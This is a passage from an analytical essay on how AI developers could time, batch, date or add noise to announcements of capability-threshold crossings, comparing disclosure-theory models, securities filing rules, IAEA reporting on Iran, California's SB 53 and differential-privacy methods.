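Unwelcome evidence is worth publishing only if it can go stale. Proof that a developer has crossed a threshold doesn't go stale, because the developer can't uncross it. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender never volunteers unwelcome evidence about a permanent state, with or without timestamps.

A developer that wants to look slow therefore needs some other reason to announce a crossing, such as a promise, a legal duty or a wish to warn defenders. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study the legal motive in a model where firms risk lawsuits for failing to disclose unfavourable information. They find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get firms to disclose information, especially if it is commercially sensitive. The same legal risk also leads firms to volunteer less good news. AI developers could likewise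 make fewer voluntary "not reached" statements, because silence would already be fairly reassuring.

A developer that wants to look advanced has no reason to save proof of a crossing for later, because a crossing is permanent. Kolb and Zhou assume that a good state can always be lost, so this is a limiting case of their model, but their formula supports the same conclusion. As the chance of losing the good state approaches zero, delay helps the developer only if observers are already almost certain that the state is good. A lead over rivals, however, can disappear, so a developer might well save an undated proof of its lead for a month when people have begun to doubt it.

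If two developers cross the same threshold on the same day, one could therefore announce it that afternoon while the other says nothing for years. Ranking them by announcement date would measure how much each wanted attention.

### More than one thing to hide

With several thresholds, a developer can do worse by staying silent than by revealing the truth. Suppose a developer that wants to look slow announced threshold 2 a year ago, and observers believe that it doubles its capability every three months. If they don't take its silence as evidence of slower progress, they will expect it to be at about threshold 4. If it has crossed threshold 3 but not threshold 4, proving this would make it look slower. This can't happen in a model with a single threshold, because observers can't suspect the developer of having crossed a higher one.

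*Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz, 2024) finds something similar in a model of a firm whose value changes every period. Each period, the manager may learn the current value and must reveal it then or never. In one example, the firm was last worth 100, its value typically changes by 10, and there is a 90 percent chance that the manager is informed. A manager who cares only about today's share price hides any value below about 91, which is also the price investors set after silence. A manager who also cares about future prices reveals some values even though silence would bring a higher price today, because silence would make investors more uncertain about the firm and so more suspicious the next time it is silent.

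That result depends on managers having only one chance to reveal each value. Kremer and colleagues point out that if managers could release old information later, they might go back to hiding any news that would look worse than saying nothing. In their setting, securities rules require prompt disclosure, so a late release would be evidence of concealment, but a developer that is free to choose its announcement dates does not face that pressure.

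Investors in the model of Guttman and colleagues read later disclosures more favourably because the manager may have several facts. The date has no bearing on the disclosed fact itself, so it can change only what investors think the manager may still be hiding. This reasoning wouldn't apply straightforwardly to a developer that wants to look fast, because a late announcement may suggest that it crossed the threshold late. If the announcement included the crossing date, observers would also know how long the developer had waited to announce it.

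Developers with many results can also choose which ones to disclose. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of people who each receive undated evidence from a predecessor and choose which parts to pass on. As messages become almost certain to arrive, people conceal everything except the most favourable evidence. An observer who receives one excellent undated result should ask how many other results the developer has.

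Kolb and Zhou only partly extend their model to several pieces of evidence. They show that if the bad state is permanent, a sender still has reason to withhold welcome evidence that is undated, and they conjecture that the sender would still release dated welcome evidence immediately. A series of thresholds removes one of the sender's reasons for admitting bad news, because observers keep drawing inferences from silence after each announcement.

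Like the models of delay rules, this model assumes that the audience already knows how often the state changes. Nobody seems to have solved the case where the audience gradually learns the rate from a series of crossings.

The value of a binding rule also depends on how observers react. Kolb and Zhou prove that their sender gains nothing on average by committing to a disclosure plan, because an audience that understands the plan will be right on average under any plan. Ely's delay rule helps the sender only because the observer does nothing until its suspicion reaches a set level. A binding rule is therefore more useful to a developer worried about a rival's single decision to speed up than to a developer whose reputation rises and falls smoothly.

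### News from outside

Other news affects when developers choose to announce. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models firms that hold private information while related public news is pending. A firm can't take back a disclosure, and if the public news is good, it may do better by having said nothing. Firms therefore hold back more than they otherwise would, and Acharya, in a summary of the paper, describes a possible "information blackout" just before the public news. If the news is bad enough, it can trigger immediate disclosures, because a firm with mediocre results now looks worse if it stays silent than if it publishes them. Good news slows disclosure, so only negative announcements cluster.

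What counts as bad news again depends on how the developer wants to look. A rival's breakthrough could prompt a developer that wants to look advanced to publish a result it had been saving. It could also prompt a developer that wants to look slow to publish its clean test results, if the breakthrough made observers suspect that every company was moving fast.

When a developer waits for an outside event to announce that it has crossed a threshold, the announcement date reflects that event more than the crossing. Suppose two developers make announcements in the same month. One crosses its next threshold four months later and the other seven months later, but both wait to announce until a third company's news in month eight. An observer would see two eight-month intervals and conclude that the developers were equally fast, although the first was 75 percent faster.

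A joint announcement in December 2026 had some of these features, although it concerned a discovery and not a capability threshold. On December 2, the US government said that American companies had reported advances affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had already told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, so the timing was coordinated. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish exact discovery timelines, so the public can't tell which company was first, or by how much.

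### What a timestamp can prove

A developer can prove that a document existed by a certain date, without revealing its contents, by publishing a *cryptographic commitment*. In a common version, the developer uses a function to compute a short fingerprint of the document and publishes only the fingerprint. When it later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the document hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance*, Anthropic did this in April 2026 for software flaws that its model had found, and promised to release the details once patches were in place.

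But a commitment proves only that evidence is at least a certain age. That is enough to show that an unwelcome result is old. A developer could still fingerprint a two-year-old clean result today and call it new. To prove that a test is recent, the developer has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as test questions picked by a public random draw that day.

Publishing a fingerprint on the day of each crossing would also reveal the date before the announcement. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish fingerprints routinely, including meaningless ones when there was no crossing to record.

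### How much of the date to show

Kolb and Zhou conclude that audiences are generally better off with timestamps, because the dates are informative and senders have less reason to delay. But the dates are a problem for a developer that wants to keep its speed secret, because observers can work out the exact intervals between thresholds from them, however late the announcements come.

Two possible compromises are for the developer to give only the half-year in which each crossing happened, or to show the exact date only to an inspector. The inspector's row in the table is based on the assumption that the public thinks any delay from zero to a year is equally likely.

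| Crossing date shown to the public | Error in the estimated rate over 24 months | Error from one six-month interval | How old could a clean result be and still pass as new, under the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 18% | 37% | It couldn't |
| Half-year only | 21% | 55% | Up to six months |
| None (inspector only) | 27% | 90% | Any age, unless the inspector objects |

Rounding mainly hides recent changes. If the first and last of the five crossings fell in half-years two years apart, the true interval would be between 18 and 30 months, so the doubling time would be between 2.3 and 3.8 months. Rounding also hides the date fully only if the developer waits for the half-year to end before announcing. A crossing announced on March 3 and dated "first half of the year" must have happened between January 1 and March 3.

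Rounding reintroduces some of the staleness problem for clean results. Suppose crossings come after two years on average and a developer publishes a clean result on July 1. If the test took place the day before, the developer is almost certainly still below the threshold. If it took place on January 1, the probability that the developer is still below is 78 percent. An observer who knows only the half-year in which the test took place would estimate about 88 percent in both cases.

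An inspector who sees the exact dates could confirm that a result is genuine and recent. This is useful and reveals little when the result is clean, but it defeats the purpose when a threshold has been crossed. If the inspector confirms that the developer announced a crossing within a week, the public learns the crossing date to within a week.

It therefore makes sense to publish the dates of clean tests and keep the dates of crossings confidential. Even so, if a developer published a dated clean result every three months and then missed one, observers would suspect a crossing in those three months, and a later announcement would confirm it. Knowing each crossing to within three months would let them estimate the average speed of progress almost as well as knowing the exact dates.

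## Reporting in batches on a fixed schedule

A developer can also make announcements on fixed dates. On the last day of every quarter, for example, it could announce each threshold it had crossed since the previous report, or state that it had crossed none. Such a *scheduled report* appears whether or not the developer has crossed a threshold, whereas an *event-triggered report* appears because it has crossed one. *Batching* means holding several crossings back and announcing them together.

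Every developer can report on the same quarterly dates, so observers can't infer any developer's speed from the schedule, as they could from a delay tailored to that developer. They also can't infer anything from silence between those dates, because nobody expects an announcement then. Developers keep a little control over timing, since postponing a test from December 30 to January 2 moves a threshold crossing into the next report.

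The calculations about thresholds are new, as are the monthly rates in the table of Iran's uranium stocks.

### How much a schedule blurs the dates

Suppose reports come every D months. A crossing may fall anywhere between two reports, so its reporting lag is equally likely to be any length from zero to D. The standard deviation of such a lag is D/√12. The error in an interval is the difference between the lags at its two ends, so its standard deviation is

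√(D²/12 + D²/12) = D/√6

Quarterly reporting therefore adds a typical error of 1.2 months to a measured interval, and annual reporting adds one of 4.9 months, however long the interval is. The last two columns of the table combine this error with the random progress in the five-threshold example.

| Reports | Blur | Share of a 24-month record | Share of one six-month interval | Error in the rate over 24 months | Error in the rate from one six-month interval |
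|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each crossing | None | None | None | 18% | 37% |
| Every 3 months | 1.2 months | 5% | 20% | 19% | 42% |
| Every 6 months | 2.4 months | 10% | 41% | 21% | 55% |
| Every 12 months | 4.9 months | 20% | 82% | 27% | 90% |

Quarterly reports do little to hide a developer's average speed of progress over two years. Annual reports increase the error in estimates of that speed by half, but over four years they raise it only from 13 to 17 percent.

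A developer with only two crossings gets much more protection from annual reports. A true interval of six months will usually look like either zero or twelve, because the two crossings land in the same report or in consecutive ones. (The formula averages over intervals of many lengths. For intervals of around six months, the blur from annual reports is nearer 93 percent than 82.)

Reporting on a fixed schedule also hides sudden jumps in speed. Suppose a developer crosses thresholds in months 5, 11, 17, 20 and 23, so that its speed doubles after month 17. With exact dates, the increase is 2.2 times its standard error, just past the usual cutoff for statistical significance. With quarterly reports, it is about 1.5 times its standard error. Annual reports would show two crossings in the first year and three in the second, a difference only about as large as its standard error.

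### What a batch still reveals

A batched report shows how many thresholds were crossed during the period, but not when. Suppose the year begins just as a developer crosses a threshold, and the next thresholds are two doublings apart, as in the five-threshold example. The table shows the probability of each count in the annual report.

| Crossings reported | Three-month doubling time | Six-month doubling time |
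|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40% |
| One | 43% | 56% |
| Two | 52% | 4% |
| Three or more | 3% | Almost never |

A report of two crossings is about 14 times as likely when the developer doubles its capability every three months as when it does so every six months. An observer who began with even odds on the two speeds would now be 93 percent sure of the faster one, without knowing when either crossing happened.

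Announcing only the highest threshold reached wouldn't hide how many were crossed that year, because anyone can subtract last year's number from this year's. If the developer said only that it had crossed at least one threshold, the evidence for the faster speed would fall from 14:1 to about 1.6:1, but a regulator wouldn't know which safeguards were due. Many sequences of dates fit the same count, and a limit on the whole series can make use of that.

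### Share ownership: Form 13F and Schedule 13D

US securities law uses both scheduled and event-triggered reports. Form 13F is a scheduled report in which investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must list what they held on the last day of each quarter. Schedule 13D is triggered when an investor who may want to influence how a company is run passes 5 percent of its shares. The investor must then file within five business days. Amendments are due within two business days of the event that requires them, according to Shearman's *SEC Accelerates Schedule 13D/G Filing Deadlines and Issues Guidance* (2023). The deadline for a first filing used to be 10 days, which a summary on JD Supra traces back to 1968.

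Schedule 13D shows much more about speed than Form 13F does. It includes the filer's trades over the previous 60 days, so readers can see how quickly the investor built its stake. Two successive 13F forms show only the net change over a quarter, so an investor could buy shares and sell them again between quarter-ends without either trade appearing. A developer can't hide a threshold crossing that way, because a crossing is permanent.

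Managers have 45 days after the end of the quarter to file Form 13F. The wait makes the data stale, but readers can still tell when the data are from because each form includes the date it describes. Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto (2018) studied 14 years of these filings in *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?* and found that managers waited 37 days on average. About 5 percent filed within two weeks, and 30 percent took the full 45 days or longer.

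The study tested several possible reasons for waiting to file. Fear of imitators didn't seem to matter, since managers who kept trading in the same direction the next quarter, and so had the most to lose from being copied, filed no later than others. Fear of *front-running*, in which traders guess a manager's next purchase and buy first, did seem to matter. Index funds and other less active investors filed later after clients had put in or withdrawn a lot of money, which makes a fund's next trades easier to guess. Hedge funds and active managers filed later when they had bought extra shares around a shareholder vote, apparently to hide their voting power.

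Researchers disagree about whether anyone can profit by copying such old information. Christoffersen and colleagues cite one study that found the lag made copying unprofitable and two that found copycats could beat the original fund after fees. Fresh data are worth more to front-runners. *Impact of reporting delays on profitability of front-running strategies against mutual funds* found significant returns from hypothetical front-running that used the most recent holdings with no delay.

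Listed companies want to know sooner who owns their shares, and in 2013 their representatives asked the regulator to cut the 45-day filing deadline to two days. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *13F rulemaking petition*, much of the data is out of date by the time it appears, though many companies still use it because they have few affordable alternatives.

If an AI law gave developers a similar filing window, those with something to hide would tend to file near the end of it, and observers could then treat a late filing as a sign of important news. The regulator could avoid this by publishing every developer's report on the same day.

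Exemptions also need care, because if developers could withhold particular crossings from a batch, they would presumably choose the ones that rivals most wanted to know about. Fund managers can ask permission to leave particular holdings off the form and disclose them later. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues found in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* that these hidden holdings performed unusually well for up to 12 months.

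### What analysts learned from quarterly reports on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, reports to its governing board on Iran every quarter. Until mid-2025, the reports gave the weight of Iran's uranium at each level of enrichment, meaning the percentage of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Observers watched the stock at 60 percent most closely, since weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched. A quarterly report on AI thresholds would give observers less information, because a weight reveals much more than a yes or no about a threshold.

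The stockpile figures behind the table's first four rows come from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025). The last row uses the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Period | Increase in 60 percent uranium | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 to May 10, 2024 | 20.6 kg | 7 kg |
| May 10 to August 17, 2024 | 22.6 kg | 7 kg |
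| August 17 to October 26, 2024 | 17.6 kg | 8 kg |
| October 26, 2024 to February 8, 2025 | 92.5 kg | 27 kg |
| February 8 to May 17, 2025 | 133.8 kg | 42 kg |

The second of Iran's two apparent accelerations is mostly an effect of the reporting schedule. On December 5, 2024, 40 days into the fourth reporting period, Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent into some of the centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant. Output jumped immediately, but the average for the whole period understates the jump because it includes the 40 slow days before it.

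Albright and colleagues knew the date of the switch, so they could calculate that Iran was making about 35 kilograms a month afterwards. The IAEA's production figures for the next period average 39 kilograms a month. The stock grew slightly faster than that because Iran mixed in some lower-grade uranium, which the agency counted in the 60 percent category.

The analysts could also tell that the new pace wouldn't last. Iran was using 112 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a month and making only 12, so its stock was shrinking by 100 kilograms a month and would run out in about six months. The next quarterly report showed that the stock had fallen by 332 kilograms in 98 days, or 103 kilograms a month, close to the rate they had calculated.

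These calculations are no longer possible. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The agency still reports every quarter. But by June 2026 it could not give the size or location of Iran's uranium stocks or the status of its centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

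In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency again had little to measure for its next quarterly report, on November 13. In that report, it said it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

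An AI developer could meet a quarterly reporting schedule without measuring anything, by stating in each report that it had not yet run the relevant tests. A reporting rule would therefore need to require the tests as well as the report.

### Reporting rules for AI in 2026

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires both scheduled and event-triggered reports. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California State Assembly analysts describe such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Summaries are due every three months, but *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes a clause that lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule".

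Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The state office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents every year from January 1, 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis.

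Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic also promised public risk reports every three to six months when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

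| Report | Interval or trigger | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State office |
| California, critical incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Authorities |
| California, incident summary | Every year from 2027 | Public |
| California, transparency report | Before deploying a new or substantially modified model | Public |
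| EU code, model report | Before putting a model on the market | AI Office |
| EU code, serious incident | Within two days (infrastructure) or five days (cybersecurity breach) | AI Office |
| Anthropic, risk report | Every three to six months | Public |

None of these triggers is a capability crossing, since a model can pass a threshold long before its release and without causing an incident. California's confidential record is probably the most useful for measuring the speed of progress. If the quarterly summaries rated internal models against fixed thresholds, the state office could date each crossing to within three months. If a developer chose annual summaries instead, the errors would be much larger, as the last row of the blur table shows.

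Anthropic's range of three to six months leaves it some choice about when to publish. A company could publish early when it had good news and wait the full six months when it didn't, and observers would again have to guess why a report appeared when it did. A fixed date within the range would prevent this.

California's public summary may also be less anonymous than it sounds. According to the Institute for Law & AI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers under the law in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. If just two companies report, each can subtract its own incidents from the total to work out the other's. This would be harder if the law covered more companies.

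Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have already adopted frameworks similar to California's. They add that California still has choices to make, including how to sort and prioritize information about incidents. Those choices will largely determine which news waits for the annual summary.

### When the next date is too late

A fixed schedule is too slow for reporting urgent dangers. The average wait is half a period, so about six weeks for quarterly reports and six months for annual ones. In the five-threshold example, a developer that reported annually would typically be reaching the next threshold by the time it announced the previous one.

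A quarterly schedule would have worked badly for Astra. If OpenAI had waited until the end of September to give its first notice, it would have come 27 days after the model's release instead of 27 days before.

Schedules therefore need an exception for emergencies. A UN resolution asked the head of the IAEA to report "at any time" on a serious concern about Iran's nuclear commitments, and the agency issued one such report on December 6, 2024, the day after the switch at Fordow. *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran* (Albright and Burkhard, 2024) reports that Iran had told the agency of its plans on December 2. The agency asked Iran to wait until new safeguards were in place, but Iran went ahead.

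The two-page report was an effective warning. In it, the agency said that Fordow could now produce more than 34 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent a month, up from the 4.7 reported in *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return* (Davenport, 2025). Albright and Burkhard estimated a more cautious 25 kilograms. Production averaged 31.9 kilograms a month over the next two months, so the agency's figure was closer. Within a week of the report, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections at the plant (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*).

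If the agency had waited for its February report, readers would have learned of the switch more than eleven weeks later. An *out-of-cycle report*, one that appears between scheduled dates, shows that someone considered the event too important to wait, and it usually reveals the event's date to within a few days.

Iran objected to the first of these messages in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2024). It argued that the switch was not a significant change, because the enrichment level, the number of centrifuge groups and the plant's capacity had stayed the same. An AI developer could similarly argue that a new capability was only a modest extension of an old one. Specific triggers, such as the EU's deadlines for particular kinds of incident, leave less room for that argument than a general test of seriousness.

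Out-of-cycle reports also restore much of the information about speed that is lost by reporting on a schedule. Suppose a developer reports annually but announces its latest crossing immediately. The schedule then adds uncertainty only to the date of the earlier crossing, so the error in the rate from one six-month interval falls from 90 to 68 percent. If the developer announces both crossings immediately, the error is 37 percent, the same as without a schedule. If most thresholds concern urgent dangers, as OpenAI's Critical level does, out-of-cycle reports could easily become the normal way of reporting.

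If observers know that a developer would announce a Critical crossing immediately instead of waiting for its next scheduled report, each month without such an announcement is evidence that the developer hasn't crossed that threshold.

### Telling the authorities first

Under *two-track reporting*, the developer tells the authorities about each crossing immediately and tells the public on schedule, so that officials can start preparing defences at once while rivals see only a count for the period. Ding's model, in which a confidential channel provides most of the benefit of warnings, supports this approach as long as the channel doesn't leak.

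California has a similar system for safety incidents. Companies report them within days, the reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the public gets an annual summary. The exemption prevents people from getting the reports through records requests, but an official could still tell a reporter about them.

The IAEA's experience with leaks is discouraging. Its report of May 31, 2025 was marked "For official use only", and the board didn't release it until June 11. But news agencies saw it the day it was issued, according to *IAEA warns Iran has upped enriched uranium production* (Berry, 2025). Reuters also saw the November 2026 report on the day it was dated. In December 2024, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told Reuters about Iran's faster uranium enrichment before the agency confirmed it in a confidential report, according to The New Arab's *Iran dramatically accelerating uranium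 enrichment to near bomb grade, IAEA says* (2024).

One reason reports leak is that many people receive them. Thirty-four governments took part in the board's September 2026 vote on Iran. If each of 34 recipients independently had a 5 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 80 percent. With three recipients, it would be 14 percent. An AI developer should therefore send the full notice to very few people, who could pass on only what others need. A software company needs to know which flaw to fix, but not which developer's model found it or which threshold that model crossed.

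Responding to a finding can also reveal it, even if no one leaks a document. After Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses, the US government warned operators of sensitive networks three days before the companies' joint statement. The government would have had difficulty getting those operators to hurry without giving them some reason.

The regulator could collect a sealed message from every developer every week, whether or not the developer had anything to report. Someone who learned only that a developer had contacted the regulator then couldn't tell from this whether the developer had crossed a capability threshold. The weekly messages wouldn't hide an emergency meeting or a sudden round of software updates.

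A leaked crossing date undermines the schedule as much as an out-of-cycle report does. Leaks reveal the most about developers that have crossed only a few thresholds or whose speed of progress has recently changed. They reveal less about a developer with a long record, because outsiders can already estimate its average speed from the public batches.

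## Limiting what the whole series gives away

Besides delaying or scheduling announcements, a developer could limit how much they disclose in total and decide how to divide that total among them. Computer scientists have studied such limits for medical records, encrypted messages and website statistics, but apparently not for capability thresholds, so the threshold calculations here are new.

### Counting the possible histories

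Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such questions can single out one of eight equally likely possibilities, so learning which one is true takes three bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such possibilities.

Suppose a developer will cross five thresholds in five years. The crossings come in a fixed order, but several can fall in the same period. If the five years are divided into n equal periods, there are C(n + 4, 5) ways to place the crossings, where C is the binomial coefficient. With one-year periods, that is 126 ways.

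| What the developer announces | Possible histories | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The week of each crossing | About 10 billion | 33 |
| The quarter of each crossing | 42,504 | 15 |
| The year of each crossing | 126 | 7 |
| Only the final level, from none to five thresholds | 6 | 2.6 |

The first three rows apply when observers know there will be five crossings. If there could be anywhere from zero to five, the yearly figure rises to eight bits, and the other two rise by a third of a bit or less.

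A regulator could use this count to set a limit. If the limit were ten bits for up to five crossings in five years, a developer could report seven times, or about every eight and a half months. Seven reports allow 792 possible histories, while eight allow 1,287, more than the 1,024 that ten bits can distinguish. A single emergency warning issued on the day of a crossing would exceed the limit, because it could fall on any of 1,826 days, which takes almost 11 bits.

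How a developer times its announcements within a limit on total leakage also matters. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (Sathyavageeswaran, Sarwate and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which an eavesdropper can see when a sensor's encrypted updates are sent but can't read them. A server can delay each update, or it can send the latest one whenever a separate timer goes off. For the same leakage, using the timer provides fresher information. The best timer is almost regular, with each waiting time picked at random from two values one time step apart. This supports reporting on fixed dates rather than delaying the announcement of each threshold crossing separately.

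### Why a small total can still reveal the speed

These counts are upper limits, because some histories are much likelier than others. For example, five crossings in one week would be very unlikely. Much of the information in a typical history is also about random progress unrelated to the developer's underlying speed.

Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues measure disclosure by *maximal leakage*. If a record leaks at most B bits, seeing it multiplies an observer's chance of correctly guessing any secret by at most 2^B. For a reporting rule with no randomness, B is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible records, the same quantity as in the table.

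If an observer sorts developers into eight equally likely speed bands, they have a one in eight chance of guessing a developer's band before any announcement. Three bits of information could be enough to make that guess certain, and announcing only the year of each crossing can reveal up to seven bits.

Determining whether a developer doubles its capability every three months or every six takes at most one bit of information. In the five-threshold example, the exact dates over 24 months provide 0.84 bits, raising the probability of the faster speed from 50 to 98 percent. A single annual report of the number of crossings provides about 0.35 bits on average, so a few years of reports would largely settle the question.

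A limit strict enough to hide the speed of progress would leave almost nothing to announce. If an observer starts with a 50 percent chance of guessing the speed correctly, the whole series can leak at most 0.58 bits to guarantee that this chance stays at or below 75 percent. A single yes-or-no announcement made without randomness can leak one bit.

### Protecting a single event

*Differential privacy* uses randomness to hide whether any one record is in a data set. It requires that for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

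Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S]

M is the randomized method that produces the results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) extended this guarantee to results published repeatedly. One of its examples is a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. Health officials want a running count of cases, but the counts shouldn't reveal whether any particular person used the site.

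When separate noise is added to each total, the values of ε add up, so publishing 32 totals requires 32 times as much noise in each as publishing one. Their counter instead draws a random number for each of many overlapping blocks of time, from single periods up to half the record. The error in each total comes from the few blocks that contain its date, plus one random number that all the totals share.

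In *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, Chan, Shi and Song (2010) also built a counter whose error grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of periods. In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved that, under the definition above, the worst error of any method grows at least as fast as the square of that logarithm.

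With 32 monthly reports and an ε of 1, the noise in each of Dwork and colleagues' totals has a standard deviation of about 21 crossings. Noise of that size hardly matters for a website with a million visitors, but it makes the totals useless for a developer with five crossings. Such a developer could always report zero and never be wrong by more than five.

Better mathematics won't solve this problem. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries*, proved that when events are rare enough, the error of a private counter must be roughly proportional to the number of events, as it is for a counter that always reports zero. They also considered a private alarm that must stay silent until the count reaches half of a set number and go off by the time it reaches that number. If a developer issues daily reports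 for about three years with an ε of 0.1, their theorem implies that no such alarm can be 99 percent reliable both at staying silent through the first two crossings and at going off by the fifth.

### Adding noise to the thresholds

The *sparse vector technique* reports only whether a quantity has passed a threshold, which is closer to what a developer does. It draws one random number at the start and adds it to every threshold. At each check, it adds a new random number to the current value, compares the result with the noisy threshold, and reports yes or no. It stops after a preset number of yeses.

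*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that privacy loss depends on how many checks find a crossing, and presents a computer-checked proof for one version of the method. A developer that expects five crossings therefore has to add enough noise for five announcements, but it can check its models as often as it likes without adding more.

Silence gives away nothing extra because the thresholds all share the same noise. Removing one small advance from a developer's history would lower its capability slightly at every later check. Lowering all the thresholds by the same amount would then produce the same silences, so an observer can't tell whether the advance happened. Dwork and colleagues point out that with fixed thresholds, a long silence could reveal a lot, because the small leaks from each check add up.

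This reasoning is easy to get wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, examined five earlier versions and found that three offered no privacy guarantee. One published the noisy value along with each yes, and the other two did not limit the number of yeses. A fourth version was private, but with five yeses its ε could be almost eight times as large as its designers intended.

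Suppose the developer in the five-threshold example uses this technique to hide any single advance of a tenth of a doubling, with an ε of 1. It checks its models every month and will announce five crossings. Lyu and colleagues allow smaller noise when one advance can only raise later values. With that smaller noise, the standard deviation is about 0.55 doublings for the noise in the thresholds and about 0.95 doublings for the fresh noise.

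If progress is steady, each announcement comes about a month early on average, because every monthly check is another chance for the noise to trigger it. The fresh noise makes the announcement dates vary by about 1.8 months. The shared noise moves all the thresholds by the same amount, so it mostly cancels out of the intervals. Over 24 months, the error in the estimated speed rises only from 18 to 21 percent.

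More than half of the announcements would come before the developer reached the threshold, so a regulator would impose many safeguards early and some late. A rival would learn almost as much about the developer's speed as before.

### Why the trend still shows

The guarantee weakens very quickly as it covers more advances at once. If removing one advance can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^ε, removing k advances can change it by a factor of e^(kε). To protect k advances together as strongly as a single one, the developer needs k times as much noise.

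Over 24 months, a developer with a three-month doubling time gains eight doublings, and one with a six-month doubling time gains four. The difference of four doublings equals 40 advances of a tenth of a doubling each. With an ε of 1 for each advance, the guarantee allows one developer to be up to e^40 times as likely as the other to produce a given record, so it offers no practical protection. Making the noise 40 times as large would give the fresh noise a standard deviation of 38 doublings, while the thresholds are only two doublings apart.

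*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) gives a more favorable rule, in which combining k private releases weakens protection by a factor of only about the square root of k. That rule applies to publishing k results that each protect one record, so it doesn't help a developer that wants to hide k advances at once.

*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in data that companies share. A video company might add noise to its daily traffic figures to hide its average traffic. If the noise is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, the average of the noisy figures is still a fair estimate of the true average. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) adds that the estimate gets closer to the truth as the number of records grows. A developer's speed is also an average, so noise that hides individual advances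 does little to hide it.

The definition called *distribution privacy* suits this problem because it requires the published data to look nearly the same whichever of two overall patterns produced them. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) gives the example of a government hiding the proportion of low earners in a data set. Lin and colleagues warn that such methods can need very large amounts of noise, because they may have to disguise differences unrelated to the secret.

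They found it more efficient to sort the possible values into bins and publish the same output for every value in a bin. When the bins were small compared with the whole range, this usually distorted the data at most about three times as much as the best possible method in the cases they analysed. Wang and colleagues also found that bins worked better than random answers in the settings they studied. For announcement dates, binning would mean giving all developers in a range of speeds the same set of dates.

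### Announcing at predicted times

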